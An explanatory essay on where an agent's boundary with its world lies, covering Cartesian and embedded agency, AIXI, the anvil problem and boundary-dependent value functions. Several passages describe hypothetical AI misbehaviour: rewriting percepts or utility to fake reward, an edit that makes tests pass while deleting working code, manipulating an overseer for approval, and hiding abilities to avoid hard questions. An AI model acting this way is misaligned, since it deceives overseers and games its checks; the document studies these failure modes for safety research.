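# Where an agent ends and its world begins: Cartesian, embedded and hybrid models of agency

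## What it means to separate an agent from its world

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that takes in information and picks actions, and its environment is everything else. Most theories of how an agent should learn or choose start from a line between the two, called the agent-environment boundary. This boundary is easy to find for a chess program, because only moves and positions cross it. For a robot, an animal or a program that can alter the machine it runs on, a modeller can draw the boundary in several places, and what the agent controls or whether it has changed may depend on that choice.

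Suppose an AI program on a laptop reads what its user types, runs commands, and sometimes edits its own source files and restarts. The agent could be the code on the disk, in which case it changes whenever a file does. It could be the running process, which may differ from the code on the disk if a file has changed since the process loaded it. It could be the whole laptop, since a process can't run without a processor, and then a failing fan is a fault in the agent. Or, if the user approves every edit, it could be the laptop and the user together, and then much of what looked like input is communication between two parts of one agent.

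Programs of roughly this kind exist. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes one that edits its entire Python codebase, with no separate program to do the editing. The system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) also rewrites its own code, while the large pretrained model it relies on stays frozen. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) counts the frozen model as part of the agent, which it defines as the model's parameters plus a "scaffold" of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, where only the scaffold changes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a change to the code as the agent evolving only if the change persists and alters how the agent handles later tasks. None of these conventions follows from the hardware. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) points out that even in much simpler learning programs, it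 can be unclear which lines of code are the agent, especially if the programmer wrote the whole thing as one run of instructions.

A percept is what the agent receives at one step, usually an observation and a reward. For the self-editing program, these are the text that comes back after a command and a score for how many tests now pass. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks actions from what it has seen, for instance "if the last test failed, open the file that the error message names". A policy is different from the code that carries it out. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) distinguishes between the abstract mapping from percept sequences to actions and the program that implements it. If the self-editing program renames the variables in one of its files, the mapping stays the same. If it makes the file run faster, the mapping changes, because the paper defines the mapping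 as giving an output at every time step, and "nothing yet" is one of the possible outputs.

### Three kinds of model

A Cartesian model puts the agent outside the world and joins the two by fixed inputs and outputs. The name alludes to Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances, and many papers call the same model "dualistic". Arbital's *Cartesian agent* gives the common formal version, which has two Turing machines (idealised computers), one for the agent and one for the environment, with motor commands passing one way and sensory data the other. It also describes a case this version leaves out, in which someone drops an anvil on her own head and stops receiving percepts, rather than receiving a percept of an anvil or a pain signal. The laptop's equivalent is an edit that deletes the file the program needs to start.

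The Cartesian picture is still often right. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) call it accurate for programs that play chess, go or video games, and think this explains why it is so common in AI research. The standard account is in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and an animal's muscles. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, but the agent may still know how its environment works. They also require the reward to be computed outside the agent, because that computation defines the task.

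If the self-editing program can rewrite the script that computes its test score, no boundary between agent and world satisfies both the rule about control and the requirement about reward. The script is inside the agent under the rule about control, but the requirement about reward places it outside.

An embedded model treats the agent as part of the world, made of the same stuff as the rest. Such models are also called "physicalistic", "materialistic" or "naturalistic". *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) makes this idea precise by modelling the environment as a process with local rules, and the agent as an automaton that those rules simulate within a finite portion of the environment's state. The agent therefore has less capacity than its world without the modeller having to impose a limit.

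*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes three ways to model an agent and its environment. A model of the environment alone takes actions and returns observations, while a model of the agent alone takes observations and returns actions. A joint model treats the pair as a single process with no outside input, so there is nowhere to put in an action. A question such as "what would have happened if the agent had acted differently?" therefore has an obvious meaning in the environment model, where one can feed in a different action, but no obvious meaning in the joint model.

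Everitt, Leike and Hutter work out how this affects the calculation of expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are. In their embedded model, a hidden state of the world influences both the percept and the agent's own action, so an action can change the world and is also evidence about it. As an invented example, suppose the laptop's disk is failing with probability 0.1. The program chooses to make a backup 80% of the time on a failing disk, because the errors disturb its code, and 20% of the time on a sound one. The probability that the disk is failing and the program makes a backup is 0.08, and the probability that the disk is sound and the program makes a backup is 0.18. Given a backup, the probability that the disk is failing is therefore 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. Evidential decision theory uses this 31% to value the backup. Causal decision theory uses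 10%, because making a backup does not damage disks. In a Cartesian model, the modeller specifies the probability of each percept given each action, so this disagreement does not arise.

The problem gets worse when an agent makes a sequence of decisions. Everitt and colleagues find two natural ways to extend the evidential rule to this case, but only one for the causal rule. Under the evidential rule, the agent can treat either its next action alone or its whole future policy as evidence. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike acknowledges that real agents are part of their environments, but calls decision making in the embedded model "still underdeveloped" and uses the Cartesian model for the rest of the thesis. I think most theorists would agree that this was a reasonable choice for anyone who wanted to prove theorems.

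A hybrid model keeps a split between agent and environment but treats it as one of several possible splits, or as approximate. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a hybrid model of something very like the self-editing program. In the ordinary Cartesian loop, an action can affect the agent only through later percepts. In the paper's model, each action combines a world action, such as a keystroke, with the name of the policy that will choose the next action. In a second version, the agent picks its next utility function (the rule that scores how things have gone) instead of its next policy.

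The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that resets its utility function to a constant 1, the maximum. Whether it does so depends on how it computes value. If it scores the future by the utility function it will have at that point, it will expect the command to bring perfect scores forever. If it works out that its altered successor would have no reason to play well, and scores that future by its current function, it will expect the command to make it lose at chess. The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates how its edits will affect its later behaviour and judges the result by its current utility function.

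The repair assumes that the agent's next percept can depend on its world actions but not on its edits to itself. Everitt and colleagues note that this is reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. The model doesn't cover an edit that makes the laptop overheat, or one that shows up in a log the user reads.

### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast between Cartesian and embedded agents with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so to him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He looks for the presses that score best. He is smart enough to model the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Because he is not part of the game, nothing in it can change how he thinks. He never has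 to think about himself and can treat himself as an indivisible atom.

Emmy lives in the world she acts on. She has no function to feed her actions into, because her choice of action is itself a fact about that world. She is smaller than her surroundings, so she cannot hold an exact model of them. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can both improve herself and break.

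Demski and Garrabrant draw four problems from Emmy's predicament. One is decision theory, which in their sense is the problem of how an agent can choose the best action when the world is not given as a function of its actions. If Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not take an action, the usual formula for what would follow if she took it requires dividing zero by zero.

The problem of embedded world-models is how an agent can form beliefs when its model of the world must fit inside a small part of that world. Alexei can use the universal prior, a starting belief over all computable worlds that gives more weight to those with shorter programs. A world whose program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI, the idealised Cartesian agent that Marcus Hutter devised, reasons from this prior. Emmy cannot use it because it would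 not fit inside her.

Robust delegation is the problem of how an agent can build a more capable successor, including a modified future version of itself, and be confident that it will still pursue the original goals. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against one another. A search through a rich enough space of programs may find one that pursues its own goal.

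The four overlap, as Demski and Garrabrant say, and all involve the boundary between agent and world. They imagine two robots with the same code and the same experiences. Depending on where Emmy draws the line around "herself", she controls one robot's action or both. They also point out that when a theorist writes down a decision problem and tries out different agents in it, the theorist has already separated the agent from its world, which was most of the work. Emmy has no one outside her world to do this for her.

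Demski and Garrabrant argue that the basic concepts in use do not carry over from Alexei's case to Emmy's, and that builders of powerful systems would be better off with concepts that do. They say they are not predicting that real systems will fail because they are bad at decision theory.

### Two tests for a natural concept

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes an exercise on whether the line between agent and world is a free choice. A driver's actions could be what she does with the pedals and steering wheel, the torque on the tyres, the twitches of her muscles, or her choice of destination, and Sutton and Barto ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these. Two tests make the question easier to address. Each can be used to check whether a concept introduced by drawing a boundary, such as "action", "policy" or "value", belongs to the world or only to the description.

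The first test is whether the concept screens off distant detail. B screens off A from C if, once you know B, learning A doesn't help you predict C. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a die of unknown bias, where earlier rolls help you predict later ones only until you learn the bias. Similarly, once you know the text that has passed between the self-editing program and its user, knowing the contents of the laptop's memory should not help you predict what the user will type next, unless the user gets information from the laptop in some other way, such as by hearing its fan. A concept that passes this test contains all the information that distant parts of the system provide about each other, so one can ignore the rest. Wentworth and Lorell also give formal conditions under which such a summary must carry over from one modeller's description to another's, with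 the temperature of a gas as a standard example.

The second test is whether the concept still holds when the boundary moves. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) calls assumptions and guarantees in reinforcement learning "boundary dependent" if they hold or fail depending on where the modeller draws the boundary, even though the algorithm does the same thing either way. More generally, a quantity is boundary-dependent if moving the boundary changes its value even though nothing in the world has changed.

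The same changes on disk can count as self-modification under one boundary and not under another. If the agent is the code that makes decisions, the self-editing program changes its policy each time it saves a new version. If the agent is the whole laptop, and the edits depend only on its past inputs and outputs, then one fixed mapping from histories to outputs covers the entire run, including the edits, and the policy never changes. The 2016 paper on self-modification makes a closely related point about ordinary learning algorithms. Their behaviour shifts as they gather experience, but they count there as following a single policy throughout because a policy takes the whole history as its input.

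Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two modellers already agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. A summary that screens off one part from another under that division may not do so under a different one.

Wentworth and Lorell use the word "natural" themselves. Most of the researchers whose models are discussed below do not, and few of them set out to pass either test. AIXI, for example, was not designed with screening off in mind, so if its notion of an agent screens nothing off, that does not mean the model fails at the job its author gave it.

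### What a boundary costs

A model can do well on both tests and still be impractical, so each case should also cover what the model cannot represent and what it must compute. The Cartesian loop cannot represent anvils, and the widened loop for self-modifying agents cannot represent edits that heat up the laptop. Alexei has to store every game he could be playing, and no computer can meet AIXI's version of that requirement.

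Finally, some guarantees about learning stop holding. Many assume realizability, meaning that the agent initially gives some probability to the true world, and an agent smaller than its world cannot in general count on that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) finds a related failure when the world may contain other agents like oneself. AIXI does not consider environments that are also running AIXI, so theorems that assume the true environment is among those considered do not apply. Without realizability, Demski and Garrabrant warn, an agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and it may misidentify what causes what. Even then, if the agent can still carry out the Bayesian arithmetic, its total prediction error never exceeds that of any hypothesis on its list by more than a fixed amount, which depends only on that hypothesis's initial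 weight. This bounds the error in its forecasts but does not guarantee that it will act well.

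## AIXI, an agent that stands outside its world

Decision theory describes how an agent should act when it knows the probability of every outcome. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction provides a way to forecast a sequence without knowing what produces it. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter combined the two into a single agent, now called AIXI. He argued that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but acknowledged that its main drawback was that no computer can run it. AIXI is therefore a theoretical model that researchers can prove theorems about. It is also about as Cartesian as a model can be. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call it a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in its environment can overwrite its policy.

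### The definition

At each step, AIXI outputs an action and its environment returns a percept. The list of all actions and percepts so far is the history. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) identifies the agent with its policy, a function from histories to actions. An environment assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. Its percepts cannot depend on the agent's future actions. An agent in this sense has no body, and its only memory is the history it receives as input.

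AIXI doesn't know which environment it faces. It starts from the universal prior, which gives each candidate environment a weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. After each percept, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the percept, then rescales the weights. If one environment assigned the percept a probability of 0.9 and another assigned it 0.3, the first environment's weight triples relative to the second's. The weighted average of these environments is called the mixture, and AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward in the mixture.

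Demski and Garrabrant reproduce Hutter's formula for the action at step $k$, where $m$ is the last step:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that could be running the world, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. A program counts only if, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, it outputs exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The percepts before step $k$ have already happened, so they rule out every program that would have produced different ones. Each remaining program contributes a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The programs are all deterministic, so the probabilities come entirely from AIXI's uncertainty about which one is running.

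The square bracket contains the total reward from the present step to the last. Sums and maxima alternate to its left. Each sum averages over the possible next percepts, and each maximum takes the value of the best action given the history up to that point. The leftmost operator, arg max, returns the best action instead of its value.

The alternation makes AIXI explore. Suppose there are two buttons and two steps left, and AIXI gives equal weight to a world where the left button always gives a reward of 1 and a world where the right button does. A plan fixed in advance, such as pressing left twice, has an expected reward of 1. But AIXI can base its second press on the result of the first. It can press left, then press left again if it got a reward and right if it didn't. This gets 2 in one world and 1 in the other, or 1.5 on average.

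### What the boundary makes well defined

Because the channel is fixed, there is exactly one history at any time. Every policy, even one that AIXI would never follow, has a definite value in each environment, which is the reward expected when the two interact. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value.

The model also passes the screening-off test, but only by stipulation. Its definition lets the agent affect the environment only through its actions, so once you know the actions, nothing else about the agent helps you predict the percepts. To apply the definition to a real laptop, the modeller must first decide which physical events count as actions, including whether the noise of the fan does, because the definition doesn't specify this.

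By construction, no policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI's under AIXI's own starting weights. If the true environment is computable and never stops producing percepts, the expected sum of AIXI's squared prediction errors over an infinite run is at most $K \ln 2$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the environment's shortest program. For a 100-bit program, this bound is about 69. Because the sum is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero. This applies only to predictions about the results of actions AIXI takes, so if it never opens a certain door, it may never learn what is behind it.

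The larger claims have not held up as well. The overview *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) described intelligence as the ability to do well in a wide range of environments, and AIXI maximises a formal measure of this ability. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the measure is subjective, because the length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it. For pure prediction, switching to another machine changes the error bounds only by a constant. No one has proved a similar result for AIXI, and Leike and Hutter describe machines that make it misbehave drastically.

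For example, suppose that a world where all reward stops once the agent moves has a very short program on the machine, so AIXI gives that world a starting weight of 0.9. In the only other world it considers, moving gives a reward of 0.4 a step. Sitting still gives 0.1 a step in both. Over 10 steps, the expected reward is 1.0 for sitting still and 0.1 × 4.0, or 0.4, for moving, so AIXI sits still. Both worlds produce the same percepts while it does, so the weights never change and AIXI never finds out that it could safely have moved.

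Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This is because, for any two policies that differ, there is an environment that leads to the point where they first differ and then gives reward only for the first policy's choice. Leike and Hutter conclude that their results undermine all existing optimality properties for AIXI. AIXI is still optimal relative to its own prior, but this shows only that its choices fit its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are good.

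Hutter reports that an approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. But the Cartesian boundary is accurate for all of these games.

### The anvil problem

The LessWrong wiki entry *Anvil problem* traces a well-known objection to AIXI back to a comment that Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on 15 March 2008. Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to test the hypothesis that doing so would bring reward. He thought it would do this because it could not conceive of any outside event changing how it computes.

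In an invented example, a robot run by AIXI has 10 steps left. At each step it can work, for a reward of 0.4, or drop an anvil on itself, for a reward of 1. AIXI considers two worlds. In world 1, dropping the anvil gives a reward of 1 every time. In world 2, it gives that reward only once, and the robot receives nothing afterwards, whatever it does.

| Plan | World 1 | World 2 | Even odds | 0.9 on world 2 |
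|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop at once, and keep dropping | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Work at every step | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Work for nine steps, then drop | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

If AIXI gives the two worlds equal weight, it drops the anvil immediately. If it gives world 2 a weight of 0.9, it works for nine steps and drops the anvil on the last one, when it has no future rewards to lose. It switches from dropping the anvil immediately to working first when the weight on world 1 falls below 0.4.

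AIXI can learn to avoid ruin without touching the anvil, in the same way as it learns anything else, provided that the evidence arrives before it acts. Suppose it sees footage of another robot under an anvil, and that this footage is nine times as probable in world 2 as in world 1. If AIXI started with even odds, it now assigns world 2 a probability of 0.9. Neither Yudkowsky's prediction nor the claim that AIXI will protect itself is a theorem.

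The objection has more force against AIXI's predictions about what would happen to it. In AIXI's model of world 2, the rewards stop but AIXI keeps choosing actions, none of which helps. The formula takes a maximum over actions at every remaining step, whatever the robot does on the first. *Anvil problem* describes this as an assumption that the agent will always choose the maximising action, even if something has predictably destroyed the machine that makes the choices.

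*The Problem with AIXI*, an essay on the same forum, extends the point to memory. AIXI might learn to predict the readings of a sensor aimed at its own memory chips. It would still give no weight to the possibility that damaging the chips could corrupt its memories, because in its model the history is not stored anywhere. AIXI has no bridge rule, which would connect the physical state of a machine with what an agent experiences and chooses. AIXI also could not exist in any world on its list, because those worlds are computable and AIXI is not.

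### Death as missing probability

AIXI can represent the end of the interaction through a shortfall in its probabilities. Some of the programs on its list eventually stop producing output, and because of the halting problem, no algorithm can filter them all out. The probabilities AIXI gives to the possible next percepts may therefore add up to less than 1, say 0.97. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure.

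Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.03 as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die at that step, meaning that it will receive no more percepts and take no more actions. They prove that an agent that maximises reward will behave exactly as if death were a state it could never leave and in which every reward was 0, even though the designer never specifies that 0.

Whether the history ends when the anvil drops can change AIXI's choice, however. Normally, subtracting 1 from every reward does not change an agent's choices. Suppose AIXI is certain that it is in world 2, and the designer makes this subtraction. Working now yields −0.6 a step, or −6.0 in total, and dropping the anvil yields 0. If the history ends there, the total is 0, and the best plan is to drop the anvil at once. If the robot instead keeps receiving percepts with the lowest reward, which is now −1, the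 total is −9, and AIXI prefers to work.

Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. The agent seeks certain immediate death if all rewards are negative, and avoids it if rewards are never negative and at least one option has some value. The researchers tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so instead of growing more powerful. They add that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk.

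Their results on learning are stranger, because AIXI becomes more confident that it is safe the longer it survives. Suppose it gives equal weight to two worlds that are identical except that in the risky one it has a 10% chance of dying at every step. After it survives 10 steps, the weight on the risky world has fallen from 50% to about 26%, because survival was less likely there. After 50 steps the weight is about 0.5%, even if AIXI is in the risky world and still has a 10% chance of dying at each step. Only its own death could count in favour of the risky world, and it cannot learn from that.

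AIXI becomes confident that risky actions are harmless only by taking them and surviving, so it does not necessarily conclude that nothing can kill it. If one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps. The safe action produces the same percepts whether or not the cliff is deadly, so surviving gives AIXI no evidence about the cliff.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider it just as natural to read missing probability as ignorance as to read it as death, since a hypothesis that has stopped making predictions might only be a bad hypothesis. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the agent's real chance of dying.

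One of their examples has two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is multiplied by 1/2, and this discount factor halves with each later step. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, or 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 and so on, or 2/3, because the discount and the 50% chance of surviving each halve the expected reward at every step.

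The usual way of calculating value is also a special case of a method that Wyeth and Hutter take from the theory of imprecise probability. That method doesn't require the agent to think it might die. The choice of interpretation matters more for agents that pursue something other than reward. If the shortfall means death, the designer of such an agent has to decide how good or bad it is for a history to stop at each possible point.

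On either reading, the percepts stop, but the policy is still a function. None of AIXI's hypotheses includes someone replacing that policy with a different one.

### Whether AIXI could learn to protect itself

Defenders of AIXI often argue that pain could teach it to protect its body. An engineer could fit the body with sensors that lower AIXI's reward whenever something is about to cause damage, and AIXI would learn from small knocks to avoid large ones. It would not need to know that it has a body. Humans believed for centuries that their minds were separate from their bodies, and they still mostly avoided falling objects. *The Problem with AIXI* objects that it is too late to start punishing AIXI once an anvil has landed on it. That is true if the first blow is fatal, but an agent that has already suffered a hundred minor blows has experience to generalise from.

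A more technical defence concerns histories that contain actions AIXI would not have chosen. Hutter's formula specifies only what AIXI does after its own choices, so a theorist has to decide separately what it should do after someone tampers with its hardware and alters its actions. The obvious extension is for AIXI to take those actions as given, but it then learns nothing from them about its own vulnerability.

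A revised version of AIXI ignores the record of its actions and works out what it would have chosen at each step from its percepts alone. If it can also see what its body did, it will notice when its body departs from its choices and look for an explanation in the laws of its world. Engineers could interfere with its processor in small, reversible ways until it had learned when its body stops carrying out its choices. It would then expect an anvil dropped on the processor to stop its body from carrying them out permanently.

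If the interference follows a computable rule, the revised AIXI provably does as well under interference as the ordinary AIXI would in a world that had the interference built in.

The proof applies to the ideal agent, however, which any real machine would only approximate. As such a machine gained computing power, it might mistake its earlier, weaker choices for tampering. The engineers would also have to arrange the safe experiments before giving the robot access to an anvil. Still, this defence answers much of Yudkowsky's objection. An AIXI that expects its choices to have no effect after the anvil falls will avoid it, even though it never understands that it would stop making choices.

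### The reward channel

AIXI can also go wrong without any danger to itself. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that sits between an agent and its environment and lets the agent rewrite its own percepts before they arrive. If the robot spent one step setting up the box, for no reward, it could then give itself a reward of 1 at each of the nine remaining steps. Its total would be 9, against 4.0 for working. Ring and Orseau concluded that a reward-maximising agent would use the box. Of the four kinds of agent they compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved as they had hoped.

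AIXI correctly predicts what the box will do, and the box does maximise the quantity that AIXI is defined to maximise. The designer wanted the reward to stand for something in the world, but only the number crosses the boundary to AIXI, and the device that delivers it is part of the world that AIXI's actions can affect.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an agent can avoid this kind of self-delusion with a model-based utility function. Such an agent uses its history to build a model of its environment, then scores the state of the environment in that model instead of its percepts. If the self-editing program worked this way, a faked message that all tests had passed would not raise its score as long as its model showed the tests failing.

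Hibbard recognises that an agent whose utility depends on human values could also cheat by changing the humans. To prevent this, he proposes that the agent evaluate outcomes at one time from the point of view of people at another time.

Wyeth and Hutter also want to replace AIXI's reward with a wider choice of utility functions, partly because a reward-maximising AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. But their utility functions apply to histories, which contain only actions and percepts. If the delusion box fakes percepts well enough, the only sign of it in the history is the moment when the agent set it up.

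In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Xu and Hubinger ask more generally what an agent on one side of a Cartesian boundary could value. They define a Cartesian world model with environment states, observations, the agent's internal states, and actions, connected by four maps. The maps describe what the agent observes in each environment state, how an observation changes its internal state, how it acts in a given internal state, and how its actions change the environment.

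Xu and Hubinger call an agent consequential if it assigns utility to any of the states, observations or actions. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible assigns utility to states of the environment. One that wants to see a perfect virtual reality assigns it to observations, and would build itself a simulator. One that wants to be happy assigns it to its own internal states, and might put wires in its brain. People call both of the last two cases "wireheading", which Xu and Hubinger think is a confused concept, since each agent is getting what it values. AIXI's reward is part of its percepts, so on this scheme it values observations.

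A structural agent assigns utility to the maps themselves, which in practice means the map from its internal states to its actions, because that is the only one it controls. Xu and Hubinger give the example of an agent that seeks a human overseer's approval. A consequential version picks whichever action will bring the most approval, which may be persuading the overseer that it is conscious and deserves a reward. A structural version adopts the decision rule that the overseer would approve of most. An overseer is unlikely to approve of a rule that openly involves manipulating them, although a rule may look safe without being safe.

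The structural version lets an agent cheat in a different way. Evaluating a decision rule usually requires specifying which inputs it will face, and these depend on the rule. For example, people ask a search engine different questions depending on what they think it can do. An agent that scores well on easy questions therefore has a reason to hide its abilities so that people don't ask it hard ones.

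Xu and Hubinger admit that Cartesian boundaries "are part of the map, not the territory." If a structural agent came to think of itself as the whole universe, its preferences about its own structure would become preferences about the state of the world, and any safety advantage would disappear. The distinction between structural and consequential agents therefore depends on where the agent draws its boundary. This is a serious weakness in a safety property, because an agent that learns physics might well redraw that boundary.

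### The self-editing program as AIXI would see it

If AIXI controlled the laptop, it would treat an edit to its source files like any other sequence of keystrokes. The edit might change what later appears on the screen, but AIXI would assume that the policy choosing its later keystrokes stayed the same.

Suppose there are 10 steps left and ordinary work gives a reward of 0.4 per step. One edit gives a reward of 1 immediately because it makes the current tests pass, but it also deletes the code that does the work. Unless AIXI has evidence that such edits are followed by a loss of reward, it will value this one at 1 plus nine steps of work, or 4.6. It values leaving the file alone at 4.0, so it makes the edit, and the laptop receives a reward of 1 and then nothing. With the right evidence, AIXI might avoid edits of this kind, just as it might learn to avoid the anvil, but it would explain their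 effect as a change in how the world responds to its keystrokes.

AIXI has more trouble evaluating improvements. An edit might take one step and improve the program's planning so much that the program earns 0.8 a step afterwards, for a total of 7.2. Because AIXI by definition already picks the best action at every step, it assigns no value to better planning. It values the edit at nine steps of ordinary work, or 3.6, and leaves the file alone.

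AIXI is incomputable, but Hutter's original paper also defines a computable variant, AIXItl, that limits the length and running time of the programs involved. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, another LessWrong post, points out that if AIXItl's output were connected directly to its own source code, the result would no longer be AIXItl. One commenter replied that it would still be AIXItl on the first step, when it would wrongly assume that its output left its code alone. The commenter expected it to replace itself with something useless almost at once, but thought that any agent would have this problem if it started without detailed information about its environment.

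## A game-playing program whose boundary can be moved

AIXI's definition specifies exactly where its boundary lies, but the boundary of a working program can be less clear. A program that learns to play Atari games from the screen usually shrinks each image before its neural network reads it. Jiang points out that a theorist can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the agent receives small images, or as part of the agent, which then receives full-size images and shrinks them itself. This choice changes the theorist's account of what the network ought to learn, but it doesn't change how the program runs, because the network reads the same pixels and learns the same things from them either way.

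### What the network should learn

A value function gives the total future reward that a policy can expect from each state. The total usually discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. A Q-function is a value function for pairs of states and actions. It gives the reward to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. The optimal Q-function, $Q^*$, assumes the best possible policy from then on, so an agent that knew $Q^*$ could play perfectly by always taking the action with the highest value. $Q^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation:

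$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and the average is over everything that might follow. The boundary determines what a state is. Suppose that two full-size screens differ only in one pixel, which shows a bullet, and that firing ends the game with 10 points on the first screen and 2 on the second. The pixel disappears when the program shrinks the image. If the shrinking belongs to the agent, $Q^*$ for firing is 10 on the first screen and 2 on the second. If it belongs to the environment, the two screens are a single state, and $Q^*$ for firing is 6, provided that the screens are equally common and earlier images don't help tell them apart.

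Both answers are correct, but a network that reads small images can only learn the 6. This matters for proofs that an algorithm learns well, which often assume realizability. In this branch of theory, that means $Q^*$ is one of the functions the learner can represent. In the bullet example, realizability can hold if the shrinking is part of the environment, but must fail if it is part of the agent.

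### Two guarantees for one problem

Jiang demonstrates the problem with a contextual bandit, a task in which the agent sees a context, acts once and receives a reward. Here the agent has only one available action. The first description has two equally likely contexts, with a reward of 1 in context A and 0 in context B. The second has one context, and a fair coin decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. The learner has a single candidate function, which always predicts 0.5. Because this function ignores the difference between A and B, the learner does the same thing under both descriptions.

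A standard theorem guarantees that the expected reward $v$ of the learned policy satisfies

$$v\;\geq\; v^*-2\sqrt{C(\epsilon+\epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

where $v^*$ is the expected reward of the optimal policy. $C$ measures how well the data cover the available actions, and is 1 here because there is only one. $\epsilon$ is the extra squared error of the function the learner picked, compared with the best candidate. With one candidate, it is 0. $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the average squared gap between $Q^*$ and the candidate closest to it.

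In the second description, $Q^*$ is 0.5, so the gap is 0 and the theorem guarantees a reward of 0.5. In the first, $Q^*$ is 1 in context A and 0 in context B, so the candidate is wrong by 0.5 each time and the average squared gap is 0.25. The guarantee becomes $0.5-2\sqrt{0.25}=-0.5$. Since no reward is below 0, this guarantees nothing. The learner earns 0.5 on average under both descriptions because it has only one action.

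A tighter theorem would not remove the discrepancy. As Jiang notes, any bound that subtracts a term for the gap between the candidates and $Q^*$ will be below 0.5 under the first description.

### What depends on the boundary

Jiang lists the quantities that change when the boundary moves:

| Quantity | Depends on the boundary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Value functions and Q-functions, optimal or not | Yes | They assign numbers to states, and the boundary determines what a state is |
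| Optimal policy | Yes | It is the policy that follows $Q^*$ |
| Optimal value $v^*$ | Yes | It is what the optimal policy earns |
| Bellman error | Yes | It involves an average over what follows a given state |
| Expected return of a fixed policy from the starting distribution | No | Anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the scores |

In an extreme case, moving the boundary doubles the optimal value. Suppose a program earns 1 for correctly guessing a coin toss that a computer simulates with a random-number generator. If the generator's contents are hidden from the agent, the best policy earns 0.5 on average. If a theorist moves the boundary so that the state includes those contents, the toss is predictable and the optimal policy earns 1, although a program that always guesses heads still earns 0.5 on average.

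Every reinforcement learning problem has a description of this kind, in which all the random draws are fixed at the start and the rest is deterministic. Jiang calls it "boundary 0". Some learning algorithms are simpler and more reliable in deterministic worlds, but people don't always use them because the algorithms' target would be the $Q^*$ of an agent that knows every random event in advance, and no function of the screen alone comes close to that $Q^*$.

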